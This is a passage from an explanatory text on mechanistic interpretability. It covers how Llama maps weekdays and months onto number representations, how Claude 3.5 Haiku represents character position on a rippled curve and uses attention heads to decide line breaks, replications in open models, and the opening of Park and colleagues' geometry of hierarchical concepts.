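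The account fits weekdays least well. Swaps between weekday questions and ordinary sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The team has no good explanation for this and doesn't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Llama mainly uses for weekdays also can't distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 12. With Monday as 1, these sums stand for Tuesday and Friday. Llama gets too many such questions right to be confusing the two days every time, so something else in the activation must help to separate them.

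### The circle before and after the sum

These results are compatible with the earlier experiments in which changing the angle of the starting day changed the answer. Engels and colleagues changed the day on its own token, before the model did the addition, so their results did not show what later layers do with it. If Llama converts the day to a number before adding, setting the angle to Friday would change that number and therefore the answer.

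The circle of answers in Mistral's layer 25, which Engels and colleagues took as a hint of rotation, fits the same sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar circle appears after the sum, when the model is turning a number back into a day or month. But nobody has run the swaps with ordinary sums on Mistral, so Mistral could still be using rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested only counting forwards, and Llama might handle a question such as "four months before July" differently.

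The circle of months can mislead anyone seeking a short description of a model. It is easy to see, it orders the months correctly, and later layers use it, but the shapes that take part in the addition are circles of 2, 5 and 10. These have no obvious connection to the calendar, and the team found them by tracing the computation. A description in which Llama turns the circle of months by six steps would be wrong about the computation and would not predict the model's difficulty with counting past December.

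The correct description is also short. The four tasks cover 11,538 different sums: 98 for weekdays, 288 for months, 1,152 for hours and 10,000 for ordinary addition. A description with three separate clocks and an ordinary adder would be much shorter than a table of these sums, but Llama needs only the adder and a way to convert 43 names of days, months and hours into numbers and back. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a plain-language account of the same study, calls this an efficient reuse of machinery. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses its addition circuitry in very different contexts.

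The description doesn't yet cover how Llama gets from 14 to February, which the team left for future work. Llama might subtract 12 until the number is 12 or less, or it might look the month up in a table. The largest sum in the month questions is 36, so 36 entries would be enough.

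## How a model represents its position in a line of text

Position in a line of text can take more than a hundred values, so describing them as a curve is much simpler than listing them. For the seven weekdays, a list is almost as simple as a circle. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents line position along a curve and uses it to decide when to start a new line.

### Counting characters from tokens

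Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited width, including source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line's width, and the length of the next word. The input includes none of these, because each token is a number from a fixed vocabulary that doesn't indicate how many characters the token has.

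In the main example, the text is wrapped at 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

To study this, Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking each line at the last word boundary within the width. Haiku was not given the width and had to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The team also labelled each token with its character count, the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own.

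### Why a good linear fit does not mean a line

A linear probe on Haiku's activations predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the activations that represent the count lie on a curve. This is possible because the $R^2$ measures how well the activations predict the count, not how well a straight line fits them.

A simple helix shows the difference. Let $t$ run from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end, and place each position at

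$$(\cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t,\ t).$$

A probe that uses only the third coordinate recovers $t$ exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. But that coordinate accounts for only one-thirteenth (about 8%) of the variance of the points. The rest comes from the other two coordinates, which trace the circle. Even the best-fitting straight line accounts for only about half of the variance.

Gurnee and colleagues began with linear probes of this kind and made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They then used dictionary features to identify which quantities to look for.

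### Ten features and one curve

The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers at once. On the word "called" in the example, two features seemed to track the position in the line, one active at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. The team then averaged the strength of every feature at each count and found ten whose strength rose and fell smoothly as the line grew.

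The ranges of these ten features overlap, so two are active for most counts. The ranges also widen at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location, and compare the widening to the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

The ten features are one of four ways in which Gurnee and colleagues describe the same representation.

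| Description | How it gives the count for one token | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | Which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the representation |
| Six-dimensional subspace | Where the activation falls in the subspace | Intervening on the count |
| Curve in the subspace | The nearest point on the curve | Following how the model builds and compares counts |
| 150 probes, one for each count | The probability that the probes give to each count | Analysing the attention heads involved |

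The subspace consists of the six principal components that account for 95% of the variance among Haiku's 150 average activations at layer 2. In the first three components, the averages form a helix-like curve, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way. The probes were trained together as a classifier that chooses among 150 counts. They are typically off by five characters, so the model's count is approximate.

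The features and the curve are closely related. Suppose two neighbouring features have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{d}_a$ and $\mathbf{d}_b$ of length one. As the line grows, the first feature weakens as $\cos\varphi$ and the second strengthens as $\sin\varphi$. Together they rebuild

$$\cos\varphi\,\mathbf{d}_a + \sin\varphi\,\mathbf{d}_b,$$

which traces a quarter of a circle from one direction to the other. A chain of such features can therefore trace a long curve, with each feature marking one place on it. In Haiku the directions are not exactly perpendicular, but the principle holds. When the team rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result closely followed all 150 averages, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

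Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges for the count features in dictionaries of three sizes, including the widening at higher counts. They suspect that the start of the line anchors how the features divide the curve. In GPT-2, by contrast, different dictionaries divided the weekdays differently.

Some features did split. Three of them cover roughly the same character counts, from about 20 to 45, but one is active at all line widths, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active near the end of the line. A curve with the character count as its only coordinate leaves out these differences.

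### Why the curve ripples

The cosine similarity between the averages for two counts is high when the counts are close. As the gap grows, the similarity falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Engineers call such oscillation beside a sharp peak "ringing". The probes and the dictionary features have the same pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ringing with a simplified model. Imagine 150 counts spaced evenly around a circle, which avoids the complication of a line's two ends. Each count should have a vector similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to those of more distant counts. The desired similarity between counts $i$ and $j$ then depends only on the gap between them,

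$$X_{ij} = f(i-j),$$

where $f$ is a narrow peak with a height of 1. With 150 dimensions, it is easy to find vectors with exactly these similarities.

Each row of the matrix $X$ is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle, so the peak can be written as a sum of waves:

$$f = a_0 + a_1\cos\theta + a_2\cos 2\theta + a_3\cos 3\theta + \cdots, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi\,(i-j)}{150}.$$

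The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two, one for its cosine and one for its sine. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which here are the constant and the first two waves. For a very narrow peak, these eigenvalues are almost equal. Treating them as equal, and rescaling so that each vector has a length of one, gives a similarity of

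$$s(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta).$$

This is 1 for identical counts and falls to 0 at a gap of 30. It reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at a gap of about 44, returns to 0 at 60, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. This dip and rebound, called ringing, remain when there is no room for the higher waves that would cancel them in the full sum.

The vector for a count at angle $\theta$ on the circle is now

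$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right).$$

As the count goes once around the circle, the first cosine and sine pair completes one cycle and the second completes two. In a three-dimensional plot, the second pair appears as ripples on the circle made by the first. Each pair is a Fourier feature, like those in GPT-J's helix for numbers.

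### Few dimensions or clear differences

The ripples help a model to separate neighbouring counts without using many dimensions. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be as different from 43 as from 120, so a small counting error would be as harmful as a large one.

At the other extreme, the model could place all the counts along one direction. If they were equally spaced from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. With shorter vectors, neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish reliably. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before most computations, which removes much of the information that length could carry. Gibson (2025) found that GPT-2's vectors for token positions vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions, and argues that a steady length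 may help the model handle this rescaling.

A plain circle keeps all the vectors the same length, but with 150 counts, neighbours are only 2.4 degrees apart, a distance of about 4% of the radius. Adding the second wave, as in the five-dimensional example, lengthens the curve but not the vectors, so neighbours are 1.41 times as far apart. A third wave brings the total to seven dimensions and makes the distance twice that on the plain circle. The added waves use more dimensions and cause some overlap between the vectors for distant counts.

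Gurnee and colleagues also produced rippled curves without specifying any waves in advance. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with similar ringing. In three dimensions, the points formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

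The simplified model fits Haiku's curve fairly well. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much as possible. The waves don't account for the widening at higher counts. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks become narrower and the ringing stronger, as the model predicts. The derivation assumes that neighbouring counts should have similar vectors and distant ones should not, so it explains the ripples but not why training produces that pattern of similarity.

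Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, had already found a similar shape in the vectors that GPT-2 adds to its tokens to mark their order. When plotted, these vectors form a helix, though the reason was unclear at the time. They represent position in tokens rather than characters, and GPT-2 learns them directly as weights. Not every model learns this pattern. Among Meta's OPT models, only the 350-million-parameter version has similar oscillations.

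In vision models, features called curve detectors respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Chris Olah predicted that families of such features would form rippled shapes, and Liv Gorton later observed the ripples in the image model InceptionV1.

### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed its leading components at one early layer and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing the leading components made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Removing a subspace can also remove unrelated features stored in superposition, but this is less of a concern here because the count is present on nearly every token and would interfere with anything else stored in the same directions.

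The team also changed the count in the example about aluminum. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ be the average activation at count $c$. They replaced an activation $\mathbf{x}$ at the original count of 42 with

$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = \mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c .$$

This swaps only the part of the activation associated with the count. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, for a range of counts. They also changed the count for the preceding word, "also", keeping it six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent.

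With its original activations, Haiku gave a line break a probability of 0.79. If Haiku uses its character count to decide when to break a line, a much lower count should leave room for "aluminum" and make the break less likely. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This is good evidence that the subspace carries the count that later layers use, although the replacement test used a single prompt. It is weaker evidence about the curve between the measured counts, because the researchers inserted averages measured at each count. A stricter test would fit the curve with some counts left out, predict the vectors for those counts, and insert the predicted vectors into the model.

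### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat these measurements on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in models with public weights. They measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged in 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. They then found the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count and applied PCA to the average activations there.

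| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | $R^2$ of linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (range for all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

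The models with high probe scores have smooth curves on which the counts appear in order. GPT-2's shape is much less coherent, even though it has clear circles for weekdays and months and a helix for token positions. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 predicts 20% of the line breaks while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicts 64%. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matter more, particularly how much formatted text they include.

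How well a probe reads the count also doesn't reliably indicate how well a model predicts line breaks. The probe works slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, but the smaller model predicts only about half as many breaks. Gemma 3 4B has a low probe score, even though the Gemma 3 family predicts most line breaks correctly.

The online edition from T-Tech, the company where Sinii and Balagansky work, also reports that in the plane of the first two principal components, Llama's curve turned in the same direction from one count to the next 99% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-2. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, one full turn took about 155 characters. However, PCA can produce waves from any data that vary smoothly, and the counts in this test only went up to about 150, so the length of the turn may reflect the range of the measurements as much as the model. Repeating the test on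 text wrapped at 80 characters would help settle this.

Sinii (2026), *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, is an unfinished draft from a month earlier. It plots Llama's curve but still has placeholder text in place of findings. It belongs to the same project, so it does not count as a second replication.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, also in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, three components held 96.8% of the variance of the average activations. As the character count increased, two of them rotated and the third rose almost steadily, forming a helix. Removing these three dimensions made the model miss the correct line width by many more characters, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Llama, like Haiku, therefore uses the subspace that represents the count.

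Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of additional weights to move Llama's average activations closer to a perfect helix, without training the model to predict line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

Much of the improvement must come from outside the three coordinates that describe the helix. When the team copied just the cleaner helix's coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training also barely changed the helix, which accounted for 69% of the variance among individual tokens in these three coordinates before training and 73% afterwards.

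*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found similar curves in Llama 3.1 70B on a different task. Each prompt contained several random strings of the same length, between 5 and 49 characters. In the vectors that some attention heads compare, both the length of an earlier string and the position in the current one lay on curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. This extends the Haiku result to another model and task, but it is not fully independent because two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

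### Labels that miss the count

Sinii and Balagansky also looked for count features in public dictionaries for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Many were active over a limited stretch of the line, such as one in Llama that peaked at around 62 characters. In each model, the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. For Llama and Gemma 2, the directions of the selected features contained most of the curve. Checking the directions is a looser test than rebuilding the curve from how strongly each feature was active, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Haiku.

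The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting. Such labels usually come from a language model that reads the passages where a feature is most active. Those passages may have nothing in common except their position in the line, which is easy to overlook when reading for meaning. Plotting each feature's strength against the character count reveals the pattern, but a researcher would need to suspect that the count matters before making that plot.

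Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read the examples themselves. They found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on the synthetic texts. One family looked like ordinary line-break features but measured how much space was left when a line ended early. That space helps to predict the next word, because the word must have been too long to fit in it.

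## How the position count is used to break a line

In the example about aluminum, the current line has used 42 of its 50 characters, and the next word needs nine, including the space before it. Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to break the line. The graph shows which dictionary features strengthened or weakened which others on one prompt. They then looked for a simpler, geometric account of each step.

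### Counting the characters

Haiku's initial vector for each token reflects the token's length. Some early features respond to short, medium or long tokens, and probes for lengths of 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a rippled circle. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into the position count. They affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

At each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. It takes a weighted average of information from those tokens and adds the result to the current activation. In principle, a single head could count characters this way. It would start with all its weight on the line break before the current line and move a small share $\alpha$ to each new token. If the line break contributes nothing and each token contributes a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}$ multiplied by the token's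 length $\ell$, the head's output after $n$ tokens is

$$\alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \cdots + \ell_n)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The sum in brackets is the character count. However, the head would have no weight left after $1/\alpha$ tokens, and the counts in its output would all lie on one straight line.

Haiku's heads also use the line break as an anchor, but they estimate more roughly. Each head keeps its attention weight on the line break for the first few tokens, then spreads it over recent tokens. The weight left on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. Multiplying that number by the average token length, a little over four characters, gives an approximate character count. The head then adjusts this estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

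Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads. For about the first four tokens of a line, it attends only to the line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 over counts of 30 to 80. By about the eighth token, it no longer attends to the line break, and its default estimate is 40 characters. Short recent tokens shift the estimate towards 10 to 35, while tokens of five or more characters shift it above 40. If each word, the number and the comma in the aluminum line is one token, then "called" is the eighth. The tokens average just over five characters, so the head's estimate should be slightly above 40, close to the true count of 42.

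Other heads shift their attention away from the line break earlier or later, so they give information about different parts of the line. In layer 0, each head's output varies along almost a single direction, and only the sum of several outputs traces a curve. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the process with the layer 0 estimate as an extra input, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach 0.97.

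Other models may count differently, since the best layer for reading the count was never one of the first two in the open models that T-Tech tested. But T-Tech did not trace the heads that produce the count.

Haiku measures the width of earlier lines with a similar method and a partly different set of heads. It stores each line's width on the line-break token that ends it. In the aluminum prompt, the heads that compare count and width therefore need information from both the word "called" and an earlier line break.

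### Comparing the count with the line width

An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by calculating a score. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation on "called" and $\mathbf{y}$ is the activation on the line break, the score is

$$(\mathbf{W}_Q\,\mathbf{x})\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{y}),$$

where $\mathbf{W}_Q$ and $\mathbf{W}_K$ are two matrices that the head learned in training. The head converts the scores for all the available tokens into weights that add up to 1, so a token with a much higher score than the rest gets most of the weight.

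Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for character counts and 150 for line widths, then compared the directions of the two sets before and after applying the matrices of what the team calls a boundary head. Before, the probe for each count is most similar to the probe for the width with the same number, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. After, the highest similarity rises to almost 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern.

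The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. It works at any line width because its matrices move every count forward by about the same amount. The five-dimensional curve used earlier to explain the ripples shows how one matrix can do this. With 150 counts around a circle, a step of one character turns the first cosine and sine pair by 2.4 degrees and the second by 4.8. A matrix that turns the first pair by 19.2 degrees and the second by 38.4 moves any count forward by eight characters, such as from 42 to 50 or from 92 to 100.

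For most strongly curved shapes, no matrix slides the whole curve along itself. This is generally true of the curves from the simulation with attracting and repelling points. Haiku's curve can be slid this way, at least approximately, and so can any curve built from waves.

A count stored along a single direction could not support this comparison either. If both the count $i$ and the width $k$ are positions on a line, a head can only rescale and shift them before multiplying, so the score has the form

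$$(p\,i + q)(r\,k + t)$$

with $p$, $q$, $r$ and $t$ constant. For a given width, this score can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same as the line grows. It cannot peak shortly before the end. In the simplest version, $i \times k$, a count of 42 scores 2,100 with a width of 50 but 4,200 with a width of 100, where the line is less than half full. On a circle, the score can depend on the difference between the two numbers.

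This argument applies only to comparisons computed directly in an attention score. A head could instead copy the width to the current token, and later layers could subtract the count. Even then, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish if they lay on a straight line.

Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset, to determine how much space is left on a line, because a single head's output is ambiguous. If a head's attention peaks when 11 characters remain, for example, its output may be much the same at 5 as at 17. Gurnee and colleagues found this ambiguity in one of Haiku's boundary heads. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in a plane, and the numbers of remaining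 characters are evenly spaced along that curve. This plane contains 92% of the variance among the averages for different amounts of remaining space.

The team tested the plane the same way they had tested the character count. Removing it made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, which is evidence that Haiku generally uses the plane to predict line breaks. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average activation for the true number of remaining characters with the average for other numbers, and this changed the probability of a line break. That result shows, though on only one prompt, that the plane represents how much space is left.

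### Deciding whether the next word fits

Whether to break the line depends on the length of the next word as well as the number of characters remaining. With eight characters left, "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not. The features that detect the approaching end of the line, about a third of the way through the model, respond the same way whatever the next word is.

Later features combine the space left with the next word. The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is active when the likely next word would make the line too long. It raises the score for a line break and lowers the score for "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that detects the end of the line and a feature that promotes "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the next word would just fit. Some features of both kinds also lower the scores of long words. This is useful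 if the model has guessed the wrong word, because any word that continues the line must be short enough to fit.

To find a geometric version of this decision, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model, once for each number of remaining characters and once for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. If one treats them as straight lines along perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ of length one, then $r$ remaining characters and a next word of length $\ell$ give the sum

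$$r\,\mathbf{a} + \ell\,\mathbf{b}.$$

Reading this sum along $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$ gives $r - \ell$, which is negative when the word is too long. This is 8 − 9 = −1 for "aluminum" and 8 − 4 = 4 for "tin". A flat boundary separates all the combinations that need a line break from those that don't. If both quantities lay along the same direction, the sum would give only $r + \ell$. A four-character word with eight characters left would then give the same sum as an eight-character word with four left, although only the shorter word fits.

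The team drew this boundary from the averages in three dimensions and tested it on individual tokens. It separated places with a line break from places without one, and its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair, one of each kind, 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others occur because Haiku does not always predict the right next word.

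The result shows that a flat boundary can make most of these decisions correctly. As with any probe, it is weaker evidence that Haiku uses such a boundary. The attribution graph supports the general account, since it also shows Haiku combining the space left on the line with the planned word, but it covers only one prompt.

Haiku could have used a more thorough method, in which it finds all the possible words that are too long for the line and transfers their probability to the line break. To check this, the team removed the line breaks from a prompt and compared Haiku's predictions with those for the original. The next-token probabilities were quite different, which suggests that Haiku does not simply transfer probability in this way.

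### Inserting characters that disrupt the count

If the count depends on attention to the previous line break, drawing that attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for ordinary text in which the counting heads attend to something else, and found it in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. In these, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the characters `@@` instead. Git diffs use `@@` as a separator, and it can make sense to start counting from there.

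The team then inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads now split their attention between the previous line break and `@@`, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break after "called".

The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same position to test whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Half of the pairs repeated one character, and these were no more disruptive than the mixed pairs. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break moderately, but it usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a much larger effect. Most of these, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`, occur in code or as separators. The pairs that drew the most attention away from the line break also tended to reduce its probability the most.

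The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Inserting `@@` into one of them could change the answer, whichever order the options came in. When the text after `@@` was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option as shorter, as one would expect if it measures from `@@` instead of from the start of the line.

The test is useful because the researchers predicted the disruption from what the heads do elsewhere, but it does not show that the change in attention causes the whole effect. Symbols from code could also change what kind of text the model predicts next, which would change the probability of a line break. Inserting `@@` while keeping the heads' attention fixed at its original values could separate these explanations.

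### Comparing the two descriptions

Dictionary features and curves can both describe how a boundary head compares the count with the width. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the version based on features. They write each activation as a sum of dictionary features and multiply out the attention score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\,\big(\mathbf{d}_a^{\top}\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{d}_b\big) + \text{remainder}.$$

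Here $f_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ on the current token, $g_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ on the earlier token, and $\mathbf{d}_a$ and $\mathbf{d}_b$ are their directions. The bracketed expression is a fixed weight for each pair of features. The remainder includes constant terms and the dictionary's reconstruction error.

For the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, the two descriptions compare as follows.

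| | Separate features | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Strengths of ten features | Position on one curve |
| Line width | Strengths of another family of features | Position on a second curve |
| What the head does | Applies a separate weight to each pair of features | Moves the count forward and lines it up with the width |
| On "called" | A feature for counts of 35 to 50 interacts with one for lines of 40 to 60 characters | The count of 42, moved forward, lands near the line width |
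| How researchers find it | A dictionary supplies the features, which researchers then interpret | Researchers fit the curves once they know which quantities to measure |

Only two or three count features are active on a single token, so the list of features for that token is short. Describing how the head behaves in general takes a long list. If there are ten width features and ten count features, each head has 100 weights, one for each pair, and a set of three heads has 300. The list doesn't show that the weights all follow from one shift. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty the "complexity tax" and say that the curve reduces it.

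The geometric description saves fewer stored numbers than the comparison between 100 weights and one shift suggests, because the head has to match two curves in different subspaces. If each curve takes up six dimensions, the matrix between them has 36 entries, so three heads need 108. One shift can replace the matrix only if the curves are ideal, and Haiku's curve is not, because it represents large counts less precisely.

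The gain in understanding is more convincing. Someone who knows the offset can predict how the head will respond to unexamined combinations of count and width. After finding one boundary head, the team predicted that there had to be others, because a single head could not produce the curved output, and then found them.

The claim that the curve is simpler rests on the researchers' judgement in one case. They did not measure the complexity of the two descriptions, or test whether people given the curve predict the model's behaviour better than people given the features. They also chose a task that is common in training and that the model performs well, expecting such tasks to have clearer mechanisms, so other computations may be less orderly.

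### Where the geometric account stops

Gurnee and colleagues relied on the features as well as the curve. The features showed them which quantities to measure and, unexpectedly, that the model stores the line width only on line breaks. The work was slow and largely manual, and they say the result proves that such structures exist but does not provide a general method for finding them.

For the steps that depend on meaning, such as predicting that element 13 is "aluminum", they used only features. Kamath and colleagues describe a case of attention with no obvious coordinate. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and then reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally", partly because some heads attend to features that mark the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those features from the score, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. A list of interacting features describes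 this well, and it is unclear what a curve would add.

Several parts of line breaking also remain unexplained:

- how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, for instance by taking the longest or by giving recent lines more weight;
- how it adapts when the width changes within a document;
- how it allows for uncertainty in its own count;
- what it does when several words of different lengths are likely, or when the next word consists of several tokens.

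In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that one of the heads that measure line width also does at least two unrelated things on ordinary text. It links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two parts of years such as 1776, which Haiku receives as "1" and "776". It links the parts of a year strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The researchers found this limit by trying each year, after neither the attention patterns nor the feature interactions had revealed it. The geometric account may correctly describe this head's part in line breaking, but a complete description of the head would have to include these other functions.

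It is also uncertain how common this use of geometry is. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports a search for heads that "twist" the representations of bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. It scores each head by how much its query matrix changes the relative distances between the average representations of different values. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, but only 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma 2 models. The Qwen heads that twisted indentation most kept its levels largely in order. Qwen's heads also scored highly for the size of numbers, but they did not keep the sizes in order.

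These scores do not directly test the mechanism found in Haiku. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would score zero. The search also covered one quantity at a time, whereas a boundary head matches two. A closer test in an open model would measure whether a head's matrices line up the count with a slightly larger line width, as Gurnee and colleagues did. It would then change the offset to see whether the line breaks move.

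## Categories and hierarchies of concepts

Days and character counts come in a fixed order, which a curve can preserve. Most categories, such as kinds of animal, have no such order, but many belong to a hierarchy. For example, a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and an animal is an organism. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model represents a category as a solid with one corner for each member, and a hierarchy as a series of perpendicular steps.

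### Choosing how to measure angles

The theory concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability for each possible next token. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $\mathbf{u}_y$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y}$. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and its activations have 2,048 dimensions.

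The angles between output vectors are partly arbitrary, because two changes can alter them without affecting the model's behavior. The first is to multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, which preserves all the products $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u}_y$. The second is to subtract the same vector from every output vector, which shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Calling two concepts perpendicular therefore requires a rule for choosing $\mathbf{A}$.

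Park and colleagues choose it so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. A text can be in English or French and its subject can be male or female, in any combination, so the step from "king" to "queen" should be perpendicular to the step from "king" to "roi". They call the dot product under this choice the causal inner product, and estimate it with a transformation known as whitening:

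$$\mathbf{g}_y = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1/2}(\mathbf{u}_y - \bar{\mathbf{u}}).$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average output vector and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the output vectors vary in each direction and how their variations in different directions are related. After whitening, the output vectors have the same spread in every direction. The reasoning is that independent concepts should be uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and whitening makes uncorrelated directions perpendicular.

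Whitening can change angles a lot. Suppose the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 37 degrees apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

### Why "is an animal" has a length

A vector for "is an animal" should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. In particular, it should not make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". Adding $\alpha$ times a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ to the activation changes the log-odds between two words $y$ and $z$ by

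$$\alpha\,\boldsymbol{\ell}\cdot(\mathbf{g}_y - \mathbf{g}_z).$$

This is zero for every pair of animals only if $\boldsymbol{\ell}\cdot\mathbf{g}_y$ has the same value for all animal words. By the same argument, it must have a single value for all other words, and we can choose the origin so that this value is zero.

The gap between the two values supplies a natural length. Park and colleagues set the length of the vector equal to the gap measured along a vector of length one, so that

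$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\mathbf{g}_y = \begin{cases}\lVert\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

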